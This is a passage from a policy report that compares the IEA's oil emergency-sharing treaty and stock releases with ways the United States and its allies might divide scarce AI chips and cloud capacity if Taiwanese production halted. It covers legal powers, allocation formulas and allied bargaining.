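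The treaty also protects a single member that loses much more than the others. That country absorbs a loss of up to 7% of its consumption, and the other members supply the rest in proportion to how much oil they normally use. If Sweden lost 12%, for instance, it would bear 7 points itself, and the others would have to supply the remaining 5.

### The formula for each country's share

When the whole group is short, each country has a "supply right," which is its permitted consumption minus its share of the draw on reserves. For country *i*:

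supply right = (1 − r) × Cᵢ − (Rᵢ / R) × G

Here Cᵢ is the country's normal consumption, r is the required cut, Rᵢ is the country's required reserve, R is the total of all members' required reserves, and G is the group's remaining gap after every member has cut consumption. A country whose production and available imports total less than its supply right is owed the difference, and a country with more owes the excess to others.

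Suppose the group has only two members, A and B, which normally use 60 and 40 units of oil a day. Their combined supply falls by 10%, from 100 units to 90, so each has to cut its consumption by 7%. Together they may then use 93 units, 3 more than their supply. They take those 3 from reserves, in proportion to their normal net imports of 45 and 15.

| Units of oil a day | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
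| Normal consumption | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Permitted consumption after a 7% cut | 55.8 | 37.2 | 93 |
| Share of the draw on reserves | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Supply right | 53.55 | 36.45 | 90 |
| Oil each country has | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Oil owed | 5.55 to A | 5.55 by B | |

The treaty divides the draw in proportion to each country's required reserves. These equal 90 days of net imports, or 4,050 units for A and 1,350 for B, so the ratio is again three to one.

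In this example, B has slightly more oil than it normally uses, which could happen if a producer cut off A and sold more to B. Without the treaty, B could fill its tanks while A managed with a fifth less oil than usual. Under the treaty, B has to give up 5.55 units and reduce its own consumption even though it has no shortage, which any government would find hard to explain to its drivers.

The formula cuts both countries' consumption by the same percentage only while they have reserves. If supply fell to 70, each would have to cut consumption by 10%, leaving a gap of 20 units a day. A would draw 15 from its reserves and B would draw 5, so their supply rights would be only 39 and 31. After 135 days, half of the reserves would be gone, and the treaty would then require governments to decide on further measures, such as deeper cuts. Without reserves, A would have 65% of its normal oil and B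 77.5%. This makes the formula hard to apply to chips, because countries do not keep large reserves of unused ones.

The calculation assumes that every member has made its required cut and holds its required reserve, so a member that falls short on either gets no extra oil to make up the difference. The treaty has no other explicit penalty, although the official history suggests that members could deny a country some of its rights if it failed to meet its obligations.

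The formula also counts imported fuels as their crude oil equivalent. A country could therefore receive its full supply right and still be short of diesel. Under the treaty, members have to keep the usual mix of crude and refined products only "insofar as possible."

### Starting the system and moving the oil

The founders wanted sharing to begin without a political decision. In 1973 a joint response would have required unanimous agreement in the OECD, the organization of industrial countries, so one country could have blocked it. Under the treaty, the IEA's staff determine whether the loss has reached 7%. Member governments then review that finding, but the measures take effect within 24 days unless a large majority votes to stop them. As of 1994, stopping them required the votes of about three quarters of the member countries, holding at least 60% of the voting power. Neither the United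 States alone nor the European Union's members together could have stopped them.

Oil companies would have to deliver the oil. They would first rearrange their shipments voluntarily, some at the IEA's request. If that was not enough, governments could order companies under their control to ship oil to a particular country. BIS cannot use export licensing to order Nvidia to ship chips to a particular country.

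Companies worried that planning deliveries together would break competition law. The US Congress gave them a legal defense in 1975, though only for a few years at a time, and the European Commission granted them a formal exemption in 1983. The IEA also set up a center to settle disputes between buyers and sellers of shared oil, but the center had heard no cases by the end of 1994.

The receiving country has to pay for its oil. The IEA's early pricing rules were meant to prevent abnormal profits, but members later doubted that companies would voluntarily ship oil for less than they could get elsewhere. By 1994 the rules let the buyer and seller set the price, based on comparable commercial deals. A supply right is therefore a right to buy oil at roughly the market price, and it does little for a country that cannot afford that price.

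### Sweden's request in 1979

The first serious test came after the Iranian revolution, when Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978. Some members lost 7% of their supplies, although the group as a whole did not. In May 1979 Sweden asked the IEA to activate the rule for a single country. As of 1994, Sweden was the only member to have made a formal request.

Sweden's shortfall was above 7%, but the other governments did not support activation. The Governing Board, on which all members sit, asked the IEA's staff to investigate further and consult oil companies. The staff attributed the shortage to a severe winter, lower deliveries from the Soviet Union, technical problems and price controls. In June the agency found several large oil companies willing to consider helping. Sweden's supply soon improved, and the country did not need a formal allocation.

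The official history treats this as a success, and Sweden seems to have got through without lasting harm. But Sweden still had to persuade other governments, even though it had met the treaty's numerical condition. The treaty makes sharing nearly automatic only after the IEA's staff formally find that a shortage has reached the threshold. Without that finding, a country needs a majority on the Governing Board.

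A year later, Lantzke narrowed the condition. He wrote to member governments that the system was intended for shortages caused by export cuts, war or major natural disasters, not for strikes, ordinary market fluctuations, routine operating problems or shortages that would soon end. The distinction is reasonable, since otherwise a country could hold its prices down, drive sellers away and then demand oil from its neighbors. But it gave officials more room to decide that a particular shortage did not qualify.

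Turkey also reported a serious shortage during this period, caused partly by financial difficulties and a closed pipeline. The IEA looked for help, but the shortage ended when the pipeline began delivering oil again in January 1981.

### From sharing to joint stock releases

The 1979 crisis also showed that losses well below 7% could do serious damage. Members expected a shortage of about 2 million barrels a day, or roughly 5% of their consumption, and oil prices doubled within the year. In March they agreed to cut demand by that amount, but the target was not legally binding and applied only to the group as a whole, so it was hard to hold any one government responsible.

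Buyers may also have made the shortage worse by hoarding. IEA members' stocks rose from 113 days of net imports in July 1979 to 159 days two years later. Some of that increase came from lower imports, because the same stock covers more days when imports fall.

When Iran and Iraq went to war in 1980, exports fell by another 4 million barrels a day. This time governments urged companies to draw on their stocks and avoid unusual purchases on the open market. The worst was over by January 1981. Two oil analysts quoted in the official history, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, thought companies would probably have used their stocks anyway, because they had plenty of oil and high interest rates made it expensive to keep. But they believed governments had helped by encouraging companies to do so and by not bidding against one another.

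In 1984 the IEA adopted procedures for releasing stocks jointly, whether or not a loss reached 7%. It used a similar plan in January 1991, when the US-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Members made 2.5 million barrels a day available to the market and, unlike in 1979, each had a specific contribution to make. In 1995 they agreed that even after a loss of 7%, they would normally try stock releases and other measures before considering sharing.

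Releasing oil from stocks is politically much easier than sharing it, because no government has to divert shipments from its own consumers and countries don't have to agree on how much each deserves. Stored oil can also reach the market quickly, which helps prevent panic buying, while sharing would take weeks to bring fully into operation.

The oil market had also changed. By 1994 spot trade, in which buyers purchase single cargoes at the current price, had grown roughly twentyfold since the IEA's founding, so extra oil in one country could free up cargoes for others more easily than before. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* now describes the agency's system as providing additional oil to the global market. The drawback is that the oil goes to whoever pays for it, including countries that did not contribute.

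### The 2026 release

The IEA's members have released stocks together six times, in 1991, 2005, 2011, 2022 (twice) and 2026. The latest came after war with Iran broke out on February 28, 2026. By March, oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen to less than 10% of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026).

On March 11 all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the previous record was 182.7 million, in 2022. Each member could choose a timetable that suited its national circumstances. Seven months later, members had released about 330 million barrels, an average of about 1.5 million a day.

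On October 2 the G7 countries promised to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel immediately. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA* noted that the countries did not say whether this included what remained of the March pledge. The IEA's Governing Board made this clearer on October 15, when it agreed to speed up the remaining releases of about 100 million barrels. Most of this oil was already part of earlier commitments, according to *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (Schuler, 2026).

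The final total will still exceed 400 million barrels because some countries have released more than they promised and others plan to, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Governments have therefore been willing to release more of their reserves than they agreed to, at least when they could decide the amount and timing themselves.

By autumn the worst shortage was of diesel. Total oil flows through the strait had recovered to 10.9 million barrels a day in September, but the Middle East was exporting only 1.9 million barrels a day of refined products, down from 4.7 million before the war. Releasing crude from reserves eases a diesel shortage only if refineries have spare capacity to process it. The Governing Board asked members to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible and to increase refinery output where they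 could.

IEA members still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public emergency stocks in early October, including just over 200 million of diesel, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). The IEA says the diesel shortage could last well into 2027.

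## A worked case: dividing AI chips among allies after new supply stops

Governments had emergency stocks of oil to release in 2026, but they have none of AI chips. If production in Taiwan stopped, they could only divide the new chips that plants elsewhere still made and share the use of chips already in data centers. Suppose every chip factory and packaging plant in Taiwan closes for a year because of a blockade, a war or an earthquake, while plants in other countries keep running.

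### What other plants could still make

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, or processors, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That figure includes processors for phones and ordinary computers, and AI chips depend on Taiwan even more. When Epoch AI tracks the advanced wafers and packaging used in the leading designers' AI chips, it counts only those from TSMC, which does most of this work in Taiwan.

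TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes one plant there as operating but with "a long road ahead" before it could replace production in Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona, but it had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Data centers can't use unpackaged wafers, so American output would depend on how quickly other companies could take over the packaging.

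Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced foundries and could keep making chips already designed for their factories. Moving an Nvidia design to Samsung would mean redoing much of the engineering, which usually takes more than a year. Neither company could replace much of TSMC's output before the year was over.

Epoch AI's Venkat Somala reports that packaging held back AI chip production in late 2024 and that memory did so through 2025. But after a halt in Taiwan, South Korean factories could probably make far more high-bandwidth memory than the remaining processors needed, although SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks. South Korea would still be short of AI chips, despite having a surplus of this memory, which makes up 63% of the chips' component costs.

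The calculations below guess that 15% of the normal supply survives, including finished chips in warehouses, which is probably too high for a sudden stop. AI companies would also have to compete with carmakers and phone companies for the surviving factories. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of the world's output, according to Insurance Journal. Governments might have to ration factory time before they could divide up any AI chips.

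China would suffer as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The estimate traces chips of all kinds through the economy, so it does not measure the effect on AI developers. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that a war would destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing but disrupt China's own chip plants much less. Both could be right, since Chinese industry could be badly hurt while Huawei kept supplying Chinese AI companies. American officials would then have a strong reason to keep scarce chips for American developers.

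### How far computing power would fall behind

Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new AI computing power the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If new supply keeps growing at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate. The two rates are already close, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold over the past year.

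If the installed base starts at 100 and normally grows 2.5-fold a year, it should reach 250 after one year. If no new chips arrive, it stays at 100, or 40% of the expected level. After a complete halt of *t* years, it is 1/2.5ᵗ of the expected level, which is 63% after six months and 16% after two years. If 15% of the planned increase of 150 arrives, the base reaches 122.5 after one year, or 49% of the expected level.

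The chips already in place would keep working, so the world would have as much computing power as before, apart from breakdowns. But companies would postpone new models, and customers would pay more or wait longer as demand kept rising.

Better software would make up for some of this. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, according to Egan's CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). At that rate, the same chips could train 2.8 times as many such models after a year.

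### Export controls can forbid a sale but not order one

The Export Control Reform Act lets the US government restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, but gives it no general power to restrict them because of shortages. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which the newer act mostly replaced, did include that power, to protect the economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials."

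BIS would therefore have to present rationing as a security measure, which would not be difficult. One stated purpose of the 2018 law is to strengthen the US defense industrial base, and in January 2026 BIS treated American buyers' access to chips as a security matter. A company that disagreed would have trouble suing, because the law exempts export control decisions from the usual court review.

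Since export licensing cannot compel a sale, a government that wanted to give allies a definite share would need another law.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months before the International Materials Conference began dividing metals among allies. Title I of the Act lets the president make companies fill national defense orders before all others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, which could mean a factory's whole output or a data center's computing power.

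The president can use this power to control distribution in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). AI chips would probably meet both conditions if supply from Taiwan stopped.

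BIS would probably be involved here too. A 2012 executive order gave the Commerce Department the power over most industrial goods. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls that order the government's "longstanding operating manual" for the Act. BIS runs the resulting system of priority orders, so it could tell a company both where it may not send chips and whose order it must fill first.

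The United States has used the Act to hold goods back from allies before. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. It exempted manufacturers with established foreign customers if they had sold at least 80% of their American output domestically over the previous year. Officials could write a similar rule for chips in a few days, and only its exemptions would protect allies.

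The Act is in force, but its main powers expire on December 11, 2026. Congress extended them from September 30 in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The powers have lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress would probably renew them quickly in a crisis, but even a short lapse could matter a great deal, because sellers would be deciding in the first weeks who got the last chips out of Taiwan.

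A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. A war over Taiwan would easily justify declaring an emergency, so the bill would add a step without preventing rationing.

The Act's main weakness for this purpose is its limited reach abroad. The president could require Intel or TSMC's Arizona subsidiary to fill a particular order, but could not require SK Hynix to deliver memory from its plants in South Korea. Export controls apply almost everywhere but cannot compel anyone to sell. With both laws, Washington could direct most of the surviving American output and block many foreign sales, but it would still need South Korea's cooperation to build complete chips.

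The president also could not use the Act to cap prices. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. An ally with an allocation would pay roughly the market price, as it would under the oil treaty.

### Security-of-supply arrangements

Some allies can already ask for priority in the United States. The Pentagon has signed security-of-supply arrangements with countries including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, which became the 18th partner in 2024. Each side promises to help the other get defense goods on time.

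If the British defense ministry urgently needed American parts, for example, it could ask the Pentagon to support a priority rating for its order. If US officials agreed, the American supplier would have to fill that order before its unrated ones. In return, British companies can sign a voluntary code of conduct that commits them to prioritizing the Pentagon's orders.

These arrangements are not legally binding and set no quantities. They cover military needs, so they might help the British army get 500 AI chips but would do little for a British hospital or cloud company. US officials could apply the underlying law more broadly, because its definition of national defense includes "critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation," which could cover chips for an ally's power grid or hospitals.

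Another part of the Act lets companies make joint plans at the government's request, with some protection from antitrust law. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists it among the permanent provisions, which do not expire with the rest. Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies could use it to plan deliveries together, much as oil companies can under the 1974 treaty. Until at least December 11, the president can order them to carry out such a plan. After that, he might need their agreement.

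### What the chip rules would contribute

Officials could reuse much of the existing export control system. They could measure different chips in a common unit, total processing performance (TPP), and license applications already state the buyer and quantity. The foreign direct product rule applies worldwide, so BIS could control chips from Samsung's plants as well as from American ones.

Using TPP would need some care, though, because it does not count the faster memory and better connections of newer chips. According to Epoch AI, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If American buyers got the newest chips and allies got older ones with equal TPP, the division would look fair by that measure but leave the allies worse off.

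The records are also incomplete. BIS has removed the diffusion rule's reporting duties, and it receives no license applications for most sales to France or Japan. It would have to require new reports or rely on estimates such as those from Epoch AI, which uses customs records to work out each country's share.

The diffusion rule's country caps would have been nearly useless for dividing chips among allies in a shortage. Tier 1 countries had no caps, so the rule could not have settled how many chips went to Japan and how many to Germany. The roughly 150 Tier 2 caps add up to 7.5 million H100-equivalents. That is half the 15 million that companies had sold worldwide by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. A few active buyers, such as the UAE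 and Malaysia, might have reached their caps, but most countries would have found no one selling chips before they reached theirs.

### Dividing 15 units

Suppose buyers outside China would normally receive a total of 100 units of AI computing power, measured in TPP, during the year of the halt, but only 15 are available. The table shows how three rules would divide the 15 units. The demand figures are illustrative, and "others" counts as one buyer.

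| Buyer | Normal demand | Equal percentage | US buyers first | Floor of 0.5 for each foreign buyer, then equal percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 10.5 | 15 | 8.4 |
| European Union | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Japan | 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.1 |
| South Korea | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Gulf states | 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Others | 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.86 |
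| Total | 100 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If every buyer gets the same percentage of its normal demand, the United States receives 10.5 units and all the others together receive 4.5. This is the simplest rule and probably the easiest to defend in public, since every buyer loses the same share, 85%.

If American buyers come first, everyone else gets nothing. Even in a much milder crisis, with supply down only 30%, American buyers would get all 70 units they want and allies would get none. A no-delay test like the one for H200 sales to China would have this effect if BIS applied it strictly to all exports.

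The H200 rule's other limit would hardly matter here. Suppose BIS capped exports at 50% of that year's shipments to American buyers. The equal-percentage division would comply, because its 4.5 units of exports are 43% of the 10.5 units shipped to American buyers. Sellers could export up to 5 units under the cap, but it wouldn't require them to export any.

A floor helps small buyers. Giving each of the six buyers a floor of 0.5 units uses 3 of the 15 units, and the remaining 12 are divided in proportion to demand. The United States then gets 8.4 units, or 12% of its normal demand, while Britain gets 29% of its own. The EU gets 17% because it receives one floor for 27 countries. If each EU member had its own floor of 0.5, those floors would take 13.5 of the 15 units. Governments would have to agree on who counts as a buyer before they could apply a floor.

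The governments would have a similar argument over whether to count chips by location or by owner. If Microsoft wants chips for a data center in Wales, the chips could count toward British demand because they will be in Britain, or American demand because Microsoft will own them. Unless the governments choose one method, Microsoft could claim the same chips twice.

### The choice of baseline

Whether an equal percentage is neutral depends on what it is a percentage of. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so the United States has about 80% of the total outside China. The table uses a US share of 70% for new demand, on the assumption that other countries' orders are now growing faster.

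If governments used the historical share instead, the United States would get 12 units and everyone else 3. This seemingly technical choice would cut the allies' allocation by a third. Countries that had started building late or waited long for American licenses would lose the most. Saudi Arabia could reasonably object that it bought few chips in 2025 because Washington had approved so few.

Using current orders would be fairer to these countries but much easier to manipulate. If the EU doubled its claim to 20 units and nobody else changed theirs, its allocation would rise from 1.5 to 2.7. The American allocation would fall from 10.5 to 9.5 and Japan's from 0.75 to 0.68. If every other country then doubled its claim too, the shares would return to where they started, and officials would no longer have a useful record of demand.

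Contracts signed before the crisis, with deposits paid, would be harder to inflate. But buyers in a tight market often order from several suppliers and cancel later, so chip officials relying on these contracts might still count some demand twice. Officials could separate demand for defense, stockpiles and essential civilian use, as the 1951 committees did. They would then have to decide whether an American company's next big model was more essential than a Japanese bank's fraud detection.

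### Hoarding and resale

A blockade might follow months of threats, and some companies would buy as many chips as they could before it began. If the formula ignored existing stocks, these companies would keep their extra chips and still receive a full share of the remaining supply. If it counted them, the companies would have a reason to hide spare chips or install them quickly. Inspectors could recognize a warehouse full of unopened servers, but they could not easily prove that a company didn't need servers it was already running.

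Resale would be harder to stop than hoarding. Each country would receive an allocation, but the highest bidder would set the price. A Gulf company that received 0.75 units could earn more by selling them to an American AI developer than by using them. It could also rent out the chips without moving them.

Epoch AI used mainly public indictments and press reports to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The estimates cover only chips that physically entered the country, not Chinese customers' use of foreign data centers, which US rules generally permitted at the time of the estimates. An ally's data center could likewise rent its allocation to an outsider, and customs checks wouldn't detect it because the chips wouldn't cross a border.

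To prevent this, governments would need to know who was using each data center. The November 2026 rule makes data centers investigate who owns their customers, to find Chinese and other restricted companies, so many will soon have some of this information. But a French data center renting to an American company would break no rule today. Governments might tolerate such rentals because the chips would at least be used, but the allocation could then have almost no effect.

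### Where the oil formula breaks down

If the 1974 oil treaty's rules applied to the same numbers, the loss of 85 of the 100 units would be far above the 12% threshold, so each country would cut its use by 10%, bringing total use down to 90 units. Supply is 15 units, so the other 75 would come from reserves, in proportion to each country's net imports.

If every country imports all of its chips, the reserve shares match the demand shares. The United States may use 63 units and must take 52.5 from reserves, so its supply right is 10.5, the same as under an equal-percentage rule.

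Now suppose that American plants normally supply 10 of the 70 units the United States uses, while everyone else still imports everything. American net imports are then 60 of 90 units, so the formula assumes the United States draws only 50 units from reserves. Its supply right is 13, while all the other countries together get 2. This would be reasonable for oil, because countries that import more have to store more and can draw more in an emergency. With no chips in storage, the formula would reduce allies' supply to account for reserves they never had.

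A chip reserve would be expensive to keep. Somala estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a stored chip loses about a third of its replacement value in a year, while stored oil stays just as useful. Governments could store memory or raw materials more cheaply, but these would not help while nobody could make enough processors.

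The treaty's trigger would not work well either, because it measures a loss against normal consumption, and AI chip sales have no stable normal level. If deliveries stayed the same as last year, they would be 60% below the level buyers had expected from 2.5-fold growth. Governments could then disagree about whether there was no shortage or a terrible one.

The biggest difference is that oil is used up when people burn it, while chips work for years. An equal cut in new deliveries therefore does not cause an equal loss of computing power. If normal deliveries of 100 units would make the installed stock 2.5 times as large, about 67 units are already installed. If 80% of those are in the United States, it starts with about 53 units and the other countries together start with about 13.

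Without the halt, the United States would have ended the year with about 123 units and the others with 43. If all buyers receive 15% of their normal deliveries, the United States ends with 52% of what it expected and the others with 41%. To leave both at 49%, officials would have to give the United States 7.1 of the new units and the others 7.9. This result depends on the assumption that America's share of new demand is smaller than its share of installed chips. If the two shares were the same, equal percentage cuts would leave both with the same percentage of what they expected. But an ally that had just begun to build could reasonably argue that equal cuts were unfair.

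### Sharing chips that are already installed

The 67 units already installed are more than four times the new supply. If American cloud companies set aside 10% of the computing power in the United States for allied customers, they would provide about 5.3 units, more than the 4.5 units of new chips that the allies together would receive under the equal-percentage rule.

Reserving cloud capacity is not quite equivalent to owning chips, since chips that an ally owns keep working after the crisis, while a reservation may last only a year. But cloud companies could make capacity available within days, without packaging or shipping any chips, and an ordinary customer in an allied country would not need an export license to rent it.

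Under one simple scheme, each large cloud company would reserve a fixed share of its chip-hours for customers from participating countries. Governments would divide those hours among themselves and then decide which hospitals, universities or companies may use them. Customers would pay the pre-crisis price, and the cloud companies would report the hours they supply. Officials could check the total more easily than whether a foundry had delayed an order, because cloud companies already keep billing records.

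Only a few companies would have to take part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many leading AI chips the largest American cloud companies own, and governments could use these rough figures to set each company's contribution. If the companies refused, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act, which covers services and facilities as well as goods. He would have to show that serving allied customers promoted American national defense.

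Time zones would help a little. Many people use AI models during working hours, so some chips in California are less busy when it is morning in Paris. American companies could serve French customers then with little effect on their American customers. This would help less with AI agents that work through the night, or with training, which keeps chips busy for weeks at a time.

A finished model can usually run far from its users, since a short delay matters little to someone waiting for a written answer. Some work would have to stay closer to home, because a factory robot may need an immediate response and privacy or security laws may prevent a ministry from sending its data abroad. Allies could keep their own chips for these jobs and run their other work on rented chips, so the same number of chips would cover more of their essential needs.

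Sharing would still require Americans to give something up, because in a shortage American customers would want every chip-hour that an American company reserved for Britain. The reservation would also be easy to withdraw, like any rental, and a British minister would have to explain why hospitals relied on it. A treaty with a fixed notice period, or contracts paid for in advance, would protect allies better than a promise.

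### Proposals for an order of access

Two published proposals rank countries' access to AI computing power, though neither has a formula for a shortage.

Egan wanted the United States to train the most advanced models only at home and in its closest allies, while providing less advanced computing power to partners around the world. Egan named Australia and Britain, the other members of the AUKUS security partnership, as trusted partners for the most advanced work. The United States would negotiate separate partnerships with India and Brazil. It would also help the UAE and Saudi Arabia build data centers, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States.

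Egan wrote this in 2025 as a plan for expanding American influence, assuming that the United States would have chips to offer. If officials applied the same order strictly to the 15 units, the United States and its AUKUS partners would get all of them. Without Australia, which the table counts under "others," the United States would get 14.4 units and Britain 0.6. Japan and South Korea would get nothing, even though nearly all the chips would use South Korean memory.

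Egan also suggested giving partners access to useful AI applications so that they would feel less need for large data centers of their own. This recommendation would suit a shortage better, because an ally that mainly wanted medical or tax software could get it without receiving any chips.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed basing access on regulation instead of alliances. An international agency would certify each country's rules for the most advanced AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Certification would determine which countries may buy chips, but not how many each gets. In the example, if every buyer except the Gulf states and the others were certified, the five certified buyers would want 92 units and still have to divide 15 among themselves.

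Belfield also proposed that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies. That would avoid part of the problem of dividing the chips. If the American, British and Japanese governments each wanted a powerful model, they could put their chips in one place and train it once. They would still have to agree on where to put the chips, who could use the finished model, and how to share the computing power needed to run it.

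## How allies could respond to rationing

If American buyers took most of the remaining chips, allied governments would have to decide how hard to push back. Their protests in 2025 came before any of them had run short of chips, so any forecast of their behavior is partly guesswork. The best evidence comes from shortages of other goods and from June 2026, when the United States cut foreigners off from two American AI models.

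### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

The declaration attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) does not commit its signatories to share anything in a shortage. The closest it comes is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no quantities, requires no reserves and has no trigger like the oil treaty's 7% loss. The European Commission told EU governments that it was "not legally binding," according to Agence Europe's *EU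 Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join*.

Ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on November 15, 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Singapore among them. The next day, BIS filed the rule that made most Singaporean buyers apply for chip licenses, so membership gave Singapore little protection.

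The San Francisco signatories proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation, which could in principle draft a sharing plan. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. The US State Department also plans a $250 million Pax Silica fund for minerals and manufacturing. Even if the whole fund went to chips, it would buy only about 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

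### The June 2026 cutoff

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

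Lutnick's letter showed how quickly Washington could cut off its allies, though it had nothing to do with a shortage. Reuters (2026) reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The letter made no exception for allies, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

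The legal basis, which treats access to a model as an export, was also new, according to Mayer Brown. BIS had long held that using software over a network was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. If the government can lawfully control access this way, it could restrict allies' use of American models even when the chips never leave the United States.

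The letter came three days before a G7 summit in France. French President Emmanuel Macron pressed Trump to share advanced AI and called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (WOKV, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026). He also promised more money for France's own AI industry. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology should be available to all countries, but that Europe needed to catch up (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). A European Commission spokesman challenged critics to find "a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

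Diplomats said G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

The EU joined Pax Silica despite the dispute. The European Commission announced its signature on June 25 in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), while the restrictions were still in force. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also joined that month, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026).

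On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the Mythos restriction, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so the first exemption did not go to allied governments.

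Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign users got Fable back the next day, with tighter safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion. Allied complaints may have helped, but he did not mention them. Anthropic had also been working with the government on safeguards throughout.

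### Bargaining for a larger share

An ally that received too few chips would probably start by asking for more and offering something in return. Any government can do this without new legal powers. The UAE succeeded this way, but it took 14 months, longer than the year-long halt in the worked case.

A promise to buy American chips would also be worth less in a shortage. As part of its trade agreement with the United States, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. That appeals to Washington while chip companies are looking for customers, but if American buyers wanted every chip, the EU's purchases would leave fewer for them.

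In the August 2025 trade statement, the United States promised to try to facilitate exports of advanced chips to the EU once the EU had suitable security requirements in place. This is weaker than a guarantee, though the Commission told member governments that the statement guaranteed the EU's access. According to Agence Europe, the Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm this guarantee.

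American chipmakers need products from the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which gives those countries much more to bargain with than Poland or Switzerland. The EU could bargain for all its members, but only if they agree on what to ask for. France and other members wanted a firm reference to European unity before the EU joined Pax Silica, and some feared that Washington would try to divide them. The Elcano Royal Institute's paper *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy already weakens its position.

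India is a large market but does not control a comparable step in chip production. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that American officials worry about India's dependence on Chinese technology and that American AI will have to compete with local products there. That could give India some influence while Washington is trying to win customers, but less if American companies had nothing to sell.

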